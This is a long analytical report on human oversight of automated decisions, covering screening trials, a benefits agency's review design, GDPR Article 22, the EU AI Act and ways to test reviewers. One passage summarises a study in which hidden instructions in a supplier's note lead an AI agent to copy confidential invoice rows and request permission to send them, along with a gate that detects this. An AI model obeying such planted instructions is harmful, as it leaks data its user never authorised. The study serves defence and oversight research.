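Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The uncertainty ranged from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so this does not establish that AI reduced them. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it, and it did. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

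MASAI is strong evidence that a referral rule can save labour without making screening worse. But the trial combined the rule with marks on the images, so their effects can't be separated. A radiologist also read every examination, so the trial tested removing a second reader, whereas the agency would leave 825 cases with no reader.

The software sometimes gives low scores to women who turn out to have cancer, which is a reason to keep that one reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, tested the version used in MASAI and a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at screening, so a low score was not necessarily a mistake. Even so, the upgrade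 helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

### Delaying, staging and grouping actions

A holding period leaves time between a decision and its execution. The agency could send each person the reasons for a proposed stop and wait ten days before acting. If everyone received another payment in the meantime, each day's batch would include about 950 payments to people who no longer qualified. An agency that pays monthly can avoid these extra payments by running its checks ten days before each payment is due, but it then has to decide on records that are ten days older.

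A notice protects only people who receive and understand it. The agency should not follow Michigan's system in treating silence as evidence, because a failure to reply gives the agency no new information.

Staged release limits the damage from a faulty change. The faulty update described earlier caused 4,200 wrongful stops in three weeks. If the agency had first applied it to 5% of cases, the update would have caused about 210, well below the director's limit of 600. Staff would also have noticed the fault more easily, because they could have compared those cases with the rest. However, staged release also delays good updates by three weeks for most people.

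The agency can also take the more reversible action first, such as suspending a payment before closing the claim. Reversibility is a matter of degree, as *POLAR* (2026) stresses for AI agents. The agency can restart a suspended payment the next day, but restarting it will not undo an eviction. *POLAR* also works out the steps for reversing an action and shows them to the user before approval. This could help a reviewer notice when an action cannot be reversed.

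*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers by risk. An agent takes routine, reversible actions alone. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user, who has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. The middle tier suits someone who is already at the screen, but offers little protection to anyone else. The guide also suggests that a system could learn from users' habits and stop asking about actions they always approve. That is risky if users approve requests without reading them, because the system would stop asking about actions they had never reviewed.

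One approval can also cover several steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent should not ask again while it stays within the scope of a decision the user has approved. It also suggests authorising limited exploration first, so that the agent can learn enough to propose a sensible plan. People seem to examine plans more critically than single commands, since Claude Code users rejected plans far more often. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. They suggest that the agent should also complete a logical unit of work and show all the changes together for review.

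A reviewer who approves steps one at a time can also miss a violation that depends on an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request looks wrong. To recognise the violation, the user would have to know where the file's contents came from.

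### Limits that work without anyone watching

Hard limits apply even when nobody is paying attention. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run computing jobs. In its standard approval mode, agents can read logs and edit project files freely, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because doing so could loosen their own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands.

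A limit can also forbid a kind of decision altogether. *AllotNet* (2026) applies such a limit to humanitarian aid, where the system may queue applicants for human review but may not reject anyone by itself. This protects applicants from being rejected without human review, but the organisation then needs enough staff to review every queued applicant.

Hossain and colleagues built an automatic gate that tracks where each file came from and compares an action's combined effect with the user's instructions. It blocks violations and any action it lacks the evidence to judge. It detected 89.2% of the violations in a test set. For one agent, it cut the share of cases in which an unsafe action took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

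Knight Capital had a limit, but exceeding it did not stop orders. The agency could set a limit on the size of its daily batch that automatically freezes any batch exceeding it. If the number of proposals averaged 1,000 and varied only by chance, a limit of 1,050 would freeze about 14 normal batches in a year of 250 working days, and a limit of 1,100 would freeze about one every five years. Either limit would almost certainly catch the faulty update on its first day, when it would add 200 stops to the batch.

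Real numbers vary more than this, for example after a holiday, so the agency should set the limit from its own records. The limit would miss a fault that added only 20 wrong stops a day, or one that replaced justified stops with wrong ones. A limit on wrong stops found in a random sample would catch some of those faults, though more slowly.

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests triggering a human review when an agent behaves unusually or its costs accumulate. Every automatic stop also needs a person to investigate it and a condition for restarting. Otherwise, staff under pressure may simply release each batch and stop taking the alarm seriously.

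### What the reviewer sees, and when

Hossain and colleagues also tested how much the display matters. Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 actions by an AI agent, half of them unsafe.

| What the person saw | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
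| Details, user's instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The facts in the last two displays came from a separate recorder, not from the agent's account of its own work. Adding facts produced most of the improvement. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference was too uncertain to tell. When the violation ran through several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

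With better evidence, people refused more unsafe actions but also more safe ones, in almost the same proportion. By the break-even condition, all four displays would reduce total errors only if about 15% or more of the actions were unsafe, a rate few agents reach. If approving an unsafe action is ten times as harmful as refusing a safe one, the threshold falls to about 2%, and above that threshold the fuller displays prevent more harm.

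To avoid Michigan's mistake with averaged wages, the benefits agency should show its reviewers the original weekly figures.

Designers also have to choose whether people judge a case before or after they see the machine's answer. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The table covers findings on which radiologists usually agree.

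| | Saw the AI's answer first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first gave some protection against bad advice but also reduced the benefit of good advice. Those who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, equal to about 5% of their disagreements with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not make them slower. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI's answers first, 90% for those who judged first, and 94% for the AI alone.

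Based on the figures in the table, showing reviewers the AI's answer first leads to fewer errors if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If following a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, it is better for reviewers to judge before seeing the AI's answer until the AI is right about 91% of the time. The system is right in 83% of the agency's 175 uncertain cases, so by that measure reviewers should judge first. The groups were small and the differences uncertain, so the agency has a reason to try this but no proof that it would work.

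A larger trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), found no clear overall difference between doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and those who gave their own first. In the trial, 70 American doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. They scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% without AI. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

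The order also affected the AI. When doctors went first, they pasted their answers into the system, which was told to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen the doctor's answers. A second opinion that copies the first is little use as a check, so the software should withhold the person's answer until the AI has given its own.

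The human and the system can also work without seeing each other's answers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram separately. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers found this better than conventional reading, though it adds discussions and doesn't reduce the number of readings.

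Every file in the queue is there because the system proposed a stop, so reviewers already know its answer. The agency can still withhold the system's reasons until a reviewer has looked at the records and decided whether the person is entitled.

### Authority, time and practice

A refusal must take effect. In Liu and Xu's example, a doctor disputes an AI's diagnosis, and the system must accept the correction and use it. Refusing must also be safe, and reviewers should not need a manager's approval to refuse, as examiners would have needed under the design proposed in Michigan. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree. If that added a minute to each case, the agency's reviewers could handle 161 cases a day instead of 175.

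Reviewers also need a way to say that they cannot tell. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice or a financial reward declined to answer 35% of the time. With AI advice, people declined 1% of the time, or 7% when they earned money for accuracy. The reward also made them more likely to override the advice, which improved their accuracy. At the agency, when a reviewer answers "cannot tell", the payment should continue while someone makes enquiries.

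*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) tests a quota by checking that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewers' available time. The agency's present review fails this test by a wide margin. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies a similar test to single decisions. If a competent reviewer needs longer than the situation allows, the organisation should set limits in advance instead of putting the action in a review queue.

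A second reviewer can help, but only if their role is clear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer should not benefit from approving the output, and that employers should remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking.

Reviewers can lose skills when a machine does most of the work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for growths called adenomas. After AI assistance became routine, the share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. At the agency, reviewers who judge each file from the original records would practise on every case, without separate training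 sessions.

Reviewers also need a way to get the system changed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether reviewers' disagreements are used to update the system. At the agency, one faulty rule might cause ten wrong stops a day. Reviewers can correct only the stops that reach their queue, but a developer can prevent all ten by fixing the rule.

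### A completed design for the benefits agency

The agency could combine these choices as follows.

| Layer | Arrangement | Who has the power to change or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A person reviews the 175 least certain proposals and every case in which the claimant replies to the notice | Reviewer, whose refusal binds the system until new facts arise |
| Real-time | Other stops take effect after ten days | Director, who is responsible for them as automated decisions |
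| Real-time | A batch of more than 1,100 proposals freezes | Duty manager, who can release it after checking a sample |
| Systemic | An auditor checks 35 randomly chosen stops a day from those nobody reviewed | Auditor, who can suspend a faulty rule |
| Systemic | New rules apply to 5% of cases for three weeks | Head of reviewers, who can block wider release |
| Compliance | An officer outside the payments department inspects refusals, audits and complaints | Officer, who can suspend all automatic stops |

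The system is never allowed to find that someone committed fraud, and the agency must not recover money while an objection is open. The collections manager, who previously could not halt a recovery run, gets a control to halt one.

If 60 of the 825 people outside the queue reply each day, the agency has 235 cases to review. That is 47 hours of work and requires seven reviewers. With the auditor, the agency needs eight people at work, compared with five now and 29 if it reviewed every case.

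If a third of the 20 people wrongly listed outside the queue reply, and reviewers catch 80% of those errors too, about 21 wrongful stops a day would still take effect, compared with 30 under the present review. Reviewers would cancel about four justified stops a day instead of 19. Most of the remaining wrongful stops would affect people who did not reply and whose files nobody read. *AllotNet*'s rule against automatic rejection would prohibit those stops, and a director who cannot defend them should pay for more reviewers.

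If more people reply than the reviewers can handle, the agency should keep paying each person until someone has read their file. The agency would then bear the cost of its own staff shortage and have a reason to fix it.

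## What the law requires of a human supervisor

Under the design just described, people review 235 of the benefits agency's 1,000 daily proposals, and the system decides the other 765. In the European Union, the agency would first have to deal with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made without human involvement.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

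Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping someone's benefits clearly has such an effect. The article has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The agency has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money are hardly free to refuse consent. It would therefore need a law that authorises the 765 automatic stops.

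Alternatively, the agency could have someone sign the stops. A clerk who spent five seconds on each case could sign all 1,000 in 83 minutes, for about €56 a day, compared with €8,000 for a proper review. If the signature were enough to avoid Article 22, the agency would need neither the law nor the review. Green (2022) warns in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the word "solely" creates this incentive because, read literally, it excludes any decision with even nominal human involvement. The article also has no effect on the many public systems that already leave the final decision to a person.

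The EU's data protection authorities reject the literal reading. In 2018 guidance quoted by Green, they ask for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". But guidance does not bind the courts, which have had to decide for themselves what counts as a human decision.

### SCHUFA and Uber: courts look for the real decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had reached their score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the banks made the lending decisions.

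In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The Court of Justice was also concerned that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's formal decision counted, because the bank may not know how the credit agency, SCHUFA, calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it to them.

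In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to close several drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. Uber had closed the accounts over suspected fraud and said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court noted that Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had, and that the drivers had not had a chance to speak to them.

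Both courts looked past formal decision authority to see who had real authority. Even with their rulings, it is hard to tell whether the benefits agency's original five reviewers drew strongly on the system. They let 961 of 1,000 proposals stand, which could suggest that they did, but even perfect reviewers would have let 950 stand because that many were right.

Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is automated. If a regulator enforced this strictly, reviewers could comply by rejecting sound proposals. It is more useful to ask, as the Amsterdam court did, who reviewed the case, what they knew and whether they heard from the driver.

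Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed a rewrite, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the member states dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but they still had to negotiate the final law with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

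### Britain's test and American rules on insurance denials

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

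The Act lets organisations automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British organisation therefore has less to gain than an EU one from using a nominal reviewer to keep a decision from counting as fully automated, because it would usually avoid only these safeguards rather than a ban. However, the Act gives people weaker protection against full automation. It does not set a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, though it lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

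The United States has no general equivalent, but some of its industry rules are more specific. Since 2025, a California law has barred health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run health plans for older and disabled Americans, require a health professional with relevant expertise to review a denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

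The California law specifies who the reviewer must be and what the reviewer must consider. An auditor can check whether the doctor opened the patient's history, and would have good reason to doubt a review that took 1.2 seconds, the average alleged at Cigna. But a doctor can open a file without reading it, and the law sets no minimum review time.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act, duty by duty

The AI Act regulates supervision directly, dividing the work between the *provider*, which develops a high-risk system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The main duties are in *Article 14* and *Article 26*, two pages of the European Commission's official guide to the Act.

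Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can supervise it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The first five rows of the table pair what the provider must enable supervisors to do with the deployer's most closely related duties.

| Part of the supervision | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
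|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | Enable supervisors to know its abilities and limits and notice faults | Choose people with the necessary competence and training |
| Automation bias | Enable them to stay aware that they may rely on it too much | Train and support them |
| Reading the output | Enable them to interpret it correctly | Make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
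| Overriding | Enable them to ignore, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | Give them the authority to do so |
| Stopping | Provide a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system safely | Suspend use and report it if there is reason to think that the system, even used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Identifying people remotely, such as by face | Provide or specify measures for a two-person check | Take no action until two competent people have separately confirmed the match |

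The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses such a system to make or assist decisions about them. An employer must inform its workers before using such a system in the workplace. A public authority may not use a system that is not listed in the EU's register.

The two-person check is the most concrete requirement. If each person wrongly confirmed one false match in five, and their errors were independent, both would confirm only one in 25. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will often make the same mistake, so the real gain would be smaller. EU or national lawmakers may waive the check if they consider it disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

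The other duties are less precise. Article 14 requires the provider to enable supervision "as appropriate and proportionate", and supervisors who are aware of automation bias can still be affected by it. Article 26 requires deployers to give supervisors the "necessary support", which could include enough time, but leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The agency's original review might therefore appear to meet these duties, even though it allowed 2.1 minutes for a 12-minute job. A regulator could still argue that nobody can effectively supervise a system at that pace.

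Organisations often point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight, according to an article from IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A chart can show who is assigned to the work, but it gives little evidence of whether they can do it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether the supervision works. The Act's text does not specify which of these tests regulators will demand.

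### When the duties apply, and to which systems

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, including many in public benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

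Older systems get more favourable treatment. If a private employer starts using a hiring system in November 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the duties may never apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. If the benefits agency's system is already in use and its design stays the same, the agency could therefore have nearly three years longer to comply than it would with a new system.

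The amendment did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26. It weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still requires those who supervise high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

Some of the systems that most need supervision may fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and MiDAS, Michigan's fraud-detection system, may be such software. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, so an agency that replaces an AI model with fixed rules may avoid Article 14 of the Act but would still be subject to Article 22.

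### A rule that blocks the order

American financial regulation takes a different approach in the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. A broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that appear erroneous in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

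These controls do not depend on a person noticing a problem. An inspector can test one by sending an oversized order in a safe environment and seeing whether the control rejects it. To test human supervision in the same way, the inspector would need real reviewers, cases with known answers and an agreed minimum share of errors that the reviewers must catch.

The rule already applied to Knight Capital in 2012, but the firm's $2 million limit could not stop orders. The rule also lets brokers choose their own limits, and a limit set too high offers little protection.

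This approach suits harm that a machine can measure. A machine can check an order's size and price, but a wrongful decision to stop someone's benefits looks like a justified one until someone checks the facts. A law could make the agency's freeze on large batches compulsory, but people would still have to find the wrongful decisions in batches of normal size.

### Green's objection to relying on supervisors

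Green argues that laws requiring human supervision rest on the untested assumption that people can provide it. The paper surveys 41 policy documents on government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and the manuals of American risk-scoring tools. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise the discretion of the person deciding, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

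According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from risk scores, frequently to detain people recommended for release, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining a recommendation can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong.

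This evidence varies in strength. A judge who detains someone despite a low score may know something the score leaves out, so the overrides are less troubling than the unequal treatment of people with the same score. Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Later work, such as the experiment on default court judgments, found that people could improve on a more accurate AI. The evidence supports Green's point that lawmakers should not assume people can supervise algorithms, but it does not show that people cannot.

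Green's second objection is that a human reviewer can make a bad system seem acceptable. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had previously said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, even a reviewer who caught 90% of the false matches and accepted every true one would let through about ten false matches for every four true ones. Changing or abandoning the system could do more to prevent this than disciplining the investigators.

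Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court had to decide whether the score was good enough.

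### Approval before the system goes into use

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system, including any human supervision, before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the technology became. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose.

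| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether someone intended to commit fraud takes far more discretion than checking whether two wage records match, and MiDAS had no means of judging intent. Green's scheme would have required Michigan to leave findings of fraud to people.

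If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would need evidence that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use the system, and monitoring it once it is in service. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

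This kind of evidence can cost much less than reviewing every case. An evaluation that took 500 hours at €40 an hour would cost €20,000, as much as two and a half days of full review at the benefits agency. The evaluation would also make the director answer for the decision to use the system, instead of leaving the reviewers to answer for its errors.

### What supervision still offers

Defenders of the existing laws can reply that a claimant who can reach a reviewer has someone to hear their explanation and a decision they can appeal. An evaluation completed two years earlier could not have shown that this claimant's employer entered the wrong dates.

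Green answers that a right to human review after the decision puts the burden on the person already harmed. Many people do not know about this right or cannot use it, and a remedy may come too late to prevent the damage. This is a good reason to offer the hearing before the payment stops, as the agency's ten-day notice does, rather than to remove it. Green does not propose removing the hearing, but wants the agency to show beforehand that such a safeguard works.

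Institutional review can also become a formality. A council with one evening to read a 200-page technical report is much like Aghion and Tirole's superior, who can overrule a proposal but cannot judge it. The agency writes the report, chooses the experiments and usually wants approval. The next software update may also make the approval out of date.

The AI Act requires public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them, and to describe how people will supervise the systems. This partly meets Green's proposal, but a description is not evidence that the supervision works. The 2026 amendment requires the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", to make compliance simpler. This will save careful agencies work, but it will also make it easier for others to complete the form without examining their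 own arrangements.

An evaluation before deployment can reveal that reviewers miss most errors. If it does, the agency should not rely on them to make the system acceptable, but it may still need them to listen to claimants, because a hearing can reveal facts about each person.

### Checking a compliance claim

TechDispatch lists 12 assumptions about human oversight that it describes as wrong. The list is useful for examining an organisation's account of its own compliance. Below are five claims the benefits agency might have made about its original review, compared with the relevant assumptions and the facts.

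| Claim | Assumption behind it | What the agency should check |
|---|---|---|
| "A person confirms every stop, so nothing is automated." | Human supervision means there is no automated decision | Reviewers have 2.1 minutes for a 12-minute job |
| "Reviewers may refuse any proposal." | The operator has the authority to decide | The system may propose the same stop to someone else the next day |
| "The system will flag difficult cases." | Machines hand unusual cases to people | 20 of the 50 wrong stops are outside the 175 least certain cases |
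| "The screen explains each proposal." | Explanations improve supervision | An explanation based on averaged wages can hide the error |
| "Reviewers will correct the system's mistakes." | Supervision can make up for a system's faults | 30 of the 50 wrong stops still take effect |

The list also includes assumptions about the supervisors themselves, for example that they know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable motives.

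TechDispatch says that it offers no legal interpretation, so a false claim in this table does not by itself establish a breach of the law. Its definitions are also more demanding than the UK's test, which concerns a person's involvement in the decision. TechDispatch calls oversight "meaningful" only if the oversight improves the quality of the system's decisions. A conscientious reviewer who makes the results worse might therefore pass the UK test without meeting TechDispatch's definition.

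The agency can correct the first claim without hiring anyone. Under its new design, it can record the 765 unreviewed stops as automated decisions, tell the people affected, and ask the legislature for authority if no existing law provides it.

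## Testing the arrangement before and during use

The benefits agency's new design assumes that reviewers with 12 minutes per case catch 80% of the wrong stops they see and refuse 2% of the justified ones. Nobody has measured either figure. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective supervision, and the agency can test each of them. In a handover, a person takes over when the machine fails, and the agency can time this in a drill. In error detection, a person finds and corrects wrong outputs, so the agency can plant some and count how many the reviewers find. In synergy, the person and the machine together do better than either alone, so the agency can compare their joint results with those of each working alone.

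### Comparing people, the machine and the two together

Before launch, the agency can draw a few hundred past cases at random, establish the right answer to each by a full investigation, and run the system on all of them. The agency then assigns each case at random to reviewers who see the system's output or to reviewers who don't. The sample has to include people whose payments the system would continue, because if the system proposed stopping payments in every case, the reviewers who don't see its output would still know what it was.

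Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI system each did a first reading. Four other radiologists then saw the first reader's marks and made the final decision.

| Who read the mammograms | Accuracy |
|---|---|
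| AI alone | 74.0% |
| AI, then a radiologist | 80.8% |
| One radiologist alone | 84.5% |
| Two radiologists in turn | 85.0% |

One radiologist without the AI (third row) did better than either arrangement in the first two rows. A hospital that compared only those two rows would conclude that the human check added almost seven points, and would miss this. The result is specific to this set-up. The researchers had set the AI to find as many cancers as the radiologists did, which made it raise more false alarms, and cancer was far more common than in real screening.

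The second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the first reader was an AI system, and in 13.6% when they did not. Reviewers in a test should therefore have the same information about the source of a proposal as they will have at work.

### When only some outcomes are visible

A judge can require an arrested person to deposit money, called cash bail, as a condition of release. The court later learns whether a person released without bail committed a new crime, but nobody learns what a person required to post bail would have done without it. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, nobody can simply count the judge's errors.

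*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees the machine's recommendation. Suppose this creates two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 620 | 600 |
| Released, new crime | 160 | 150 |
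| Required to pay bail | 220 | 250 |

Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would commit no new crime if released without bail. Nobody knows *N*, but the lottery makes it about the same in both groups. The judge imposed unnecessary bail on *N* − 620 people without the recommendation and on *N* − 600 with it, which is 20 more cases. With the recommendation, the judge also released ten fewer people who went on to commit a crime. If both errors count equally, the recommendation added ten errors per 1,000 cases, though the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

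The method works only if the arrested people don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, because knowing might change their behaviour. A recommendation in one case also must not affect the judge's decision in another, so the researchers used only first arrests.

The same data give a range for how well the machine would do alone. Cases where the judge and the machine agree don't affect the comparison, because both are right or both are wrong. The outcome is known when the judge released someone for whom the machine recommended bail, so the only unknown cases are those where the machine would have released someone whom the judge required to pay. The researchers calculate the best and worst results those cases could produce, and the range is narrow if there are few of them.

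One study examined 1,891 real hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a formula used a person's age and criminal history to produce risk scores and a recommendation. According to the counts in the study's 2024 preprint, the formula recommended bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate.

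The formula alone would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge did. The judge was clearly better if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which was better. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model, and it too was harsher than the judge.

These are interim results from around 40% of the trial's cases. The method also evaluates a decision only by what would have happened on release, not by whether bail would have prevented the crime. Still, the finding is consistent with a 2026 review. *Man and machine artificial intelligence and judicial decision making* describes the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions as modest or nonexistent.

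The benefits agency rarely needs this method because it can investigate a file regardless of what the reviewer decided. A bank does need it, because it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A *seeded error* is a known mistake planted in the work to test whether the supervisor catches it. Many airports use *threat image projection* to plant them every day. The X-ray machine inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag, then displays whether the security officer found it. EU rules, reproduced by Lexploria, provide for a minimum and a maximum share of such images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport found 88% of the inserted images. At many airports,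 an officer who falls below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

Real bombs are so rare that without the planted images, neither the officers nor their employer would know much about how well the officers search. Rarity also makes people search less well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of all the cases the radiologists read in that period, including the planted ones, showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases showed cancer.

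| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

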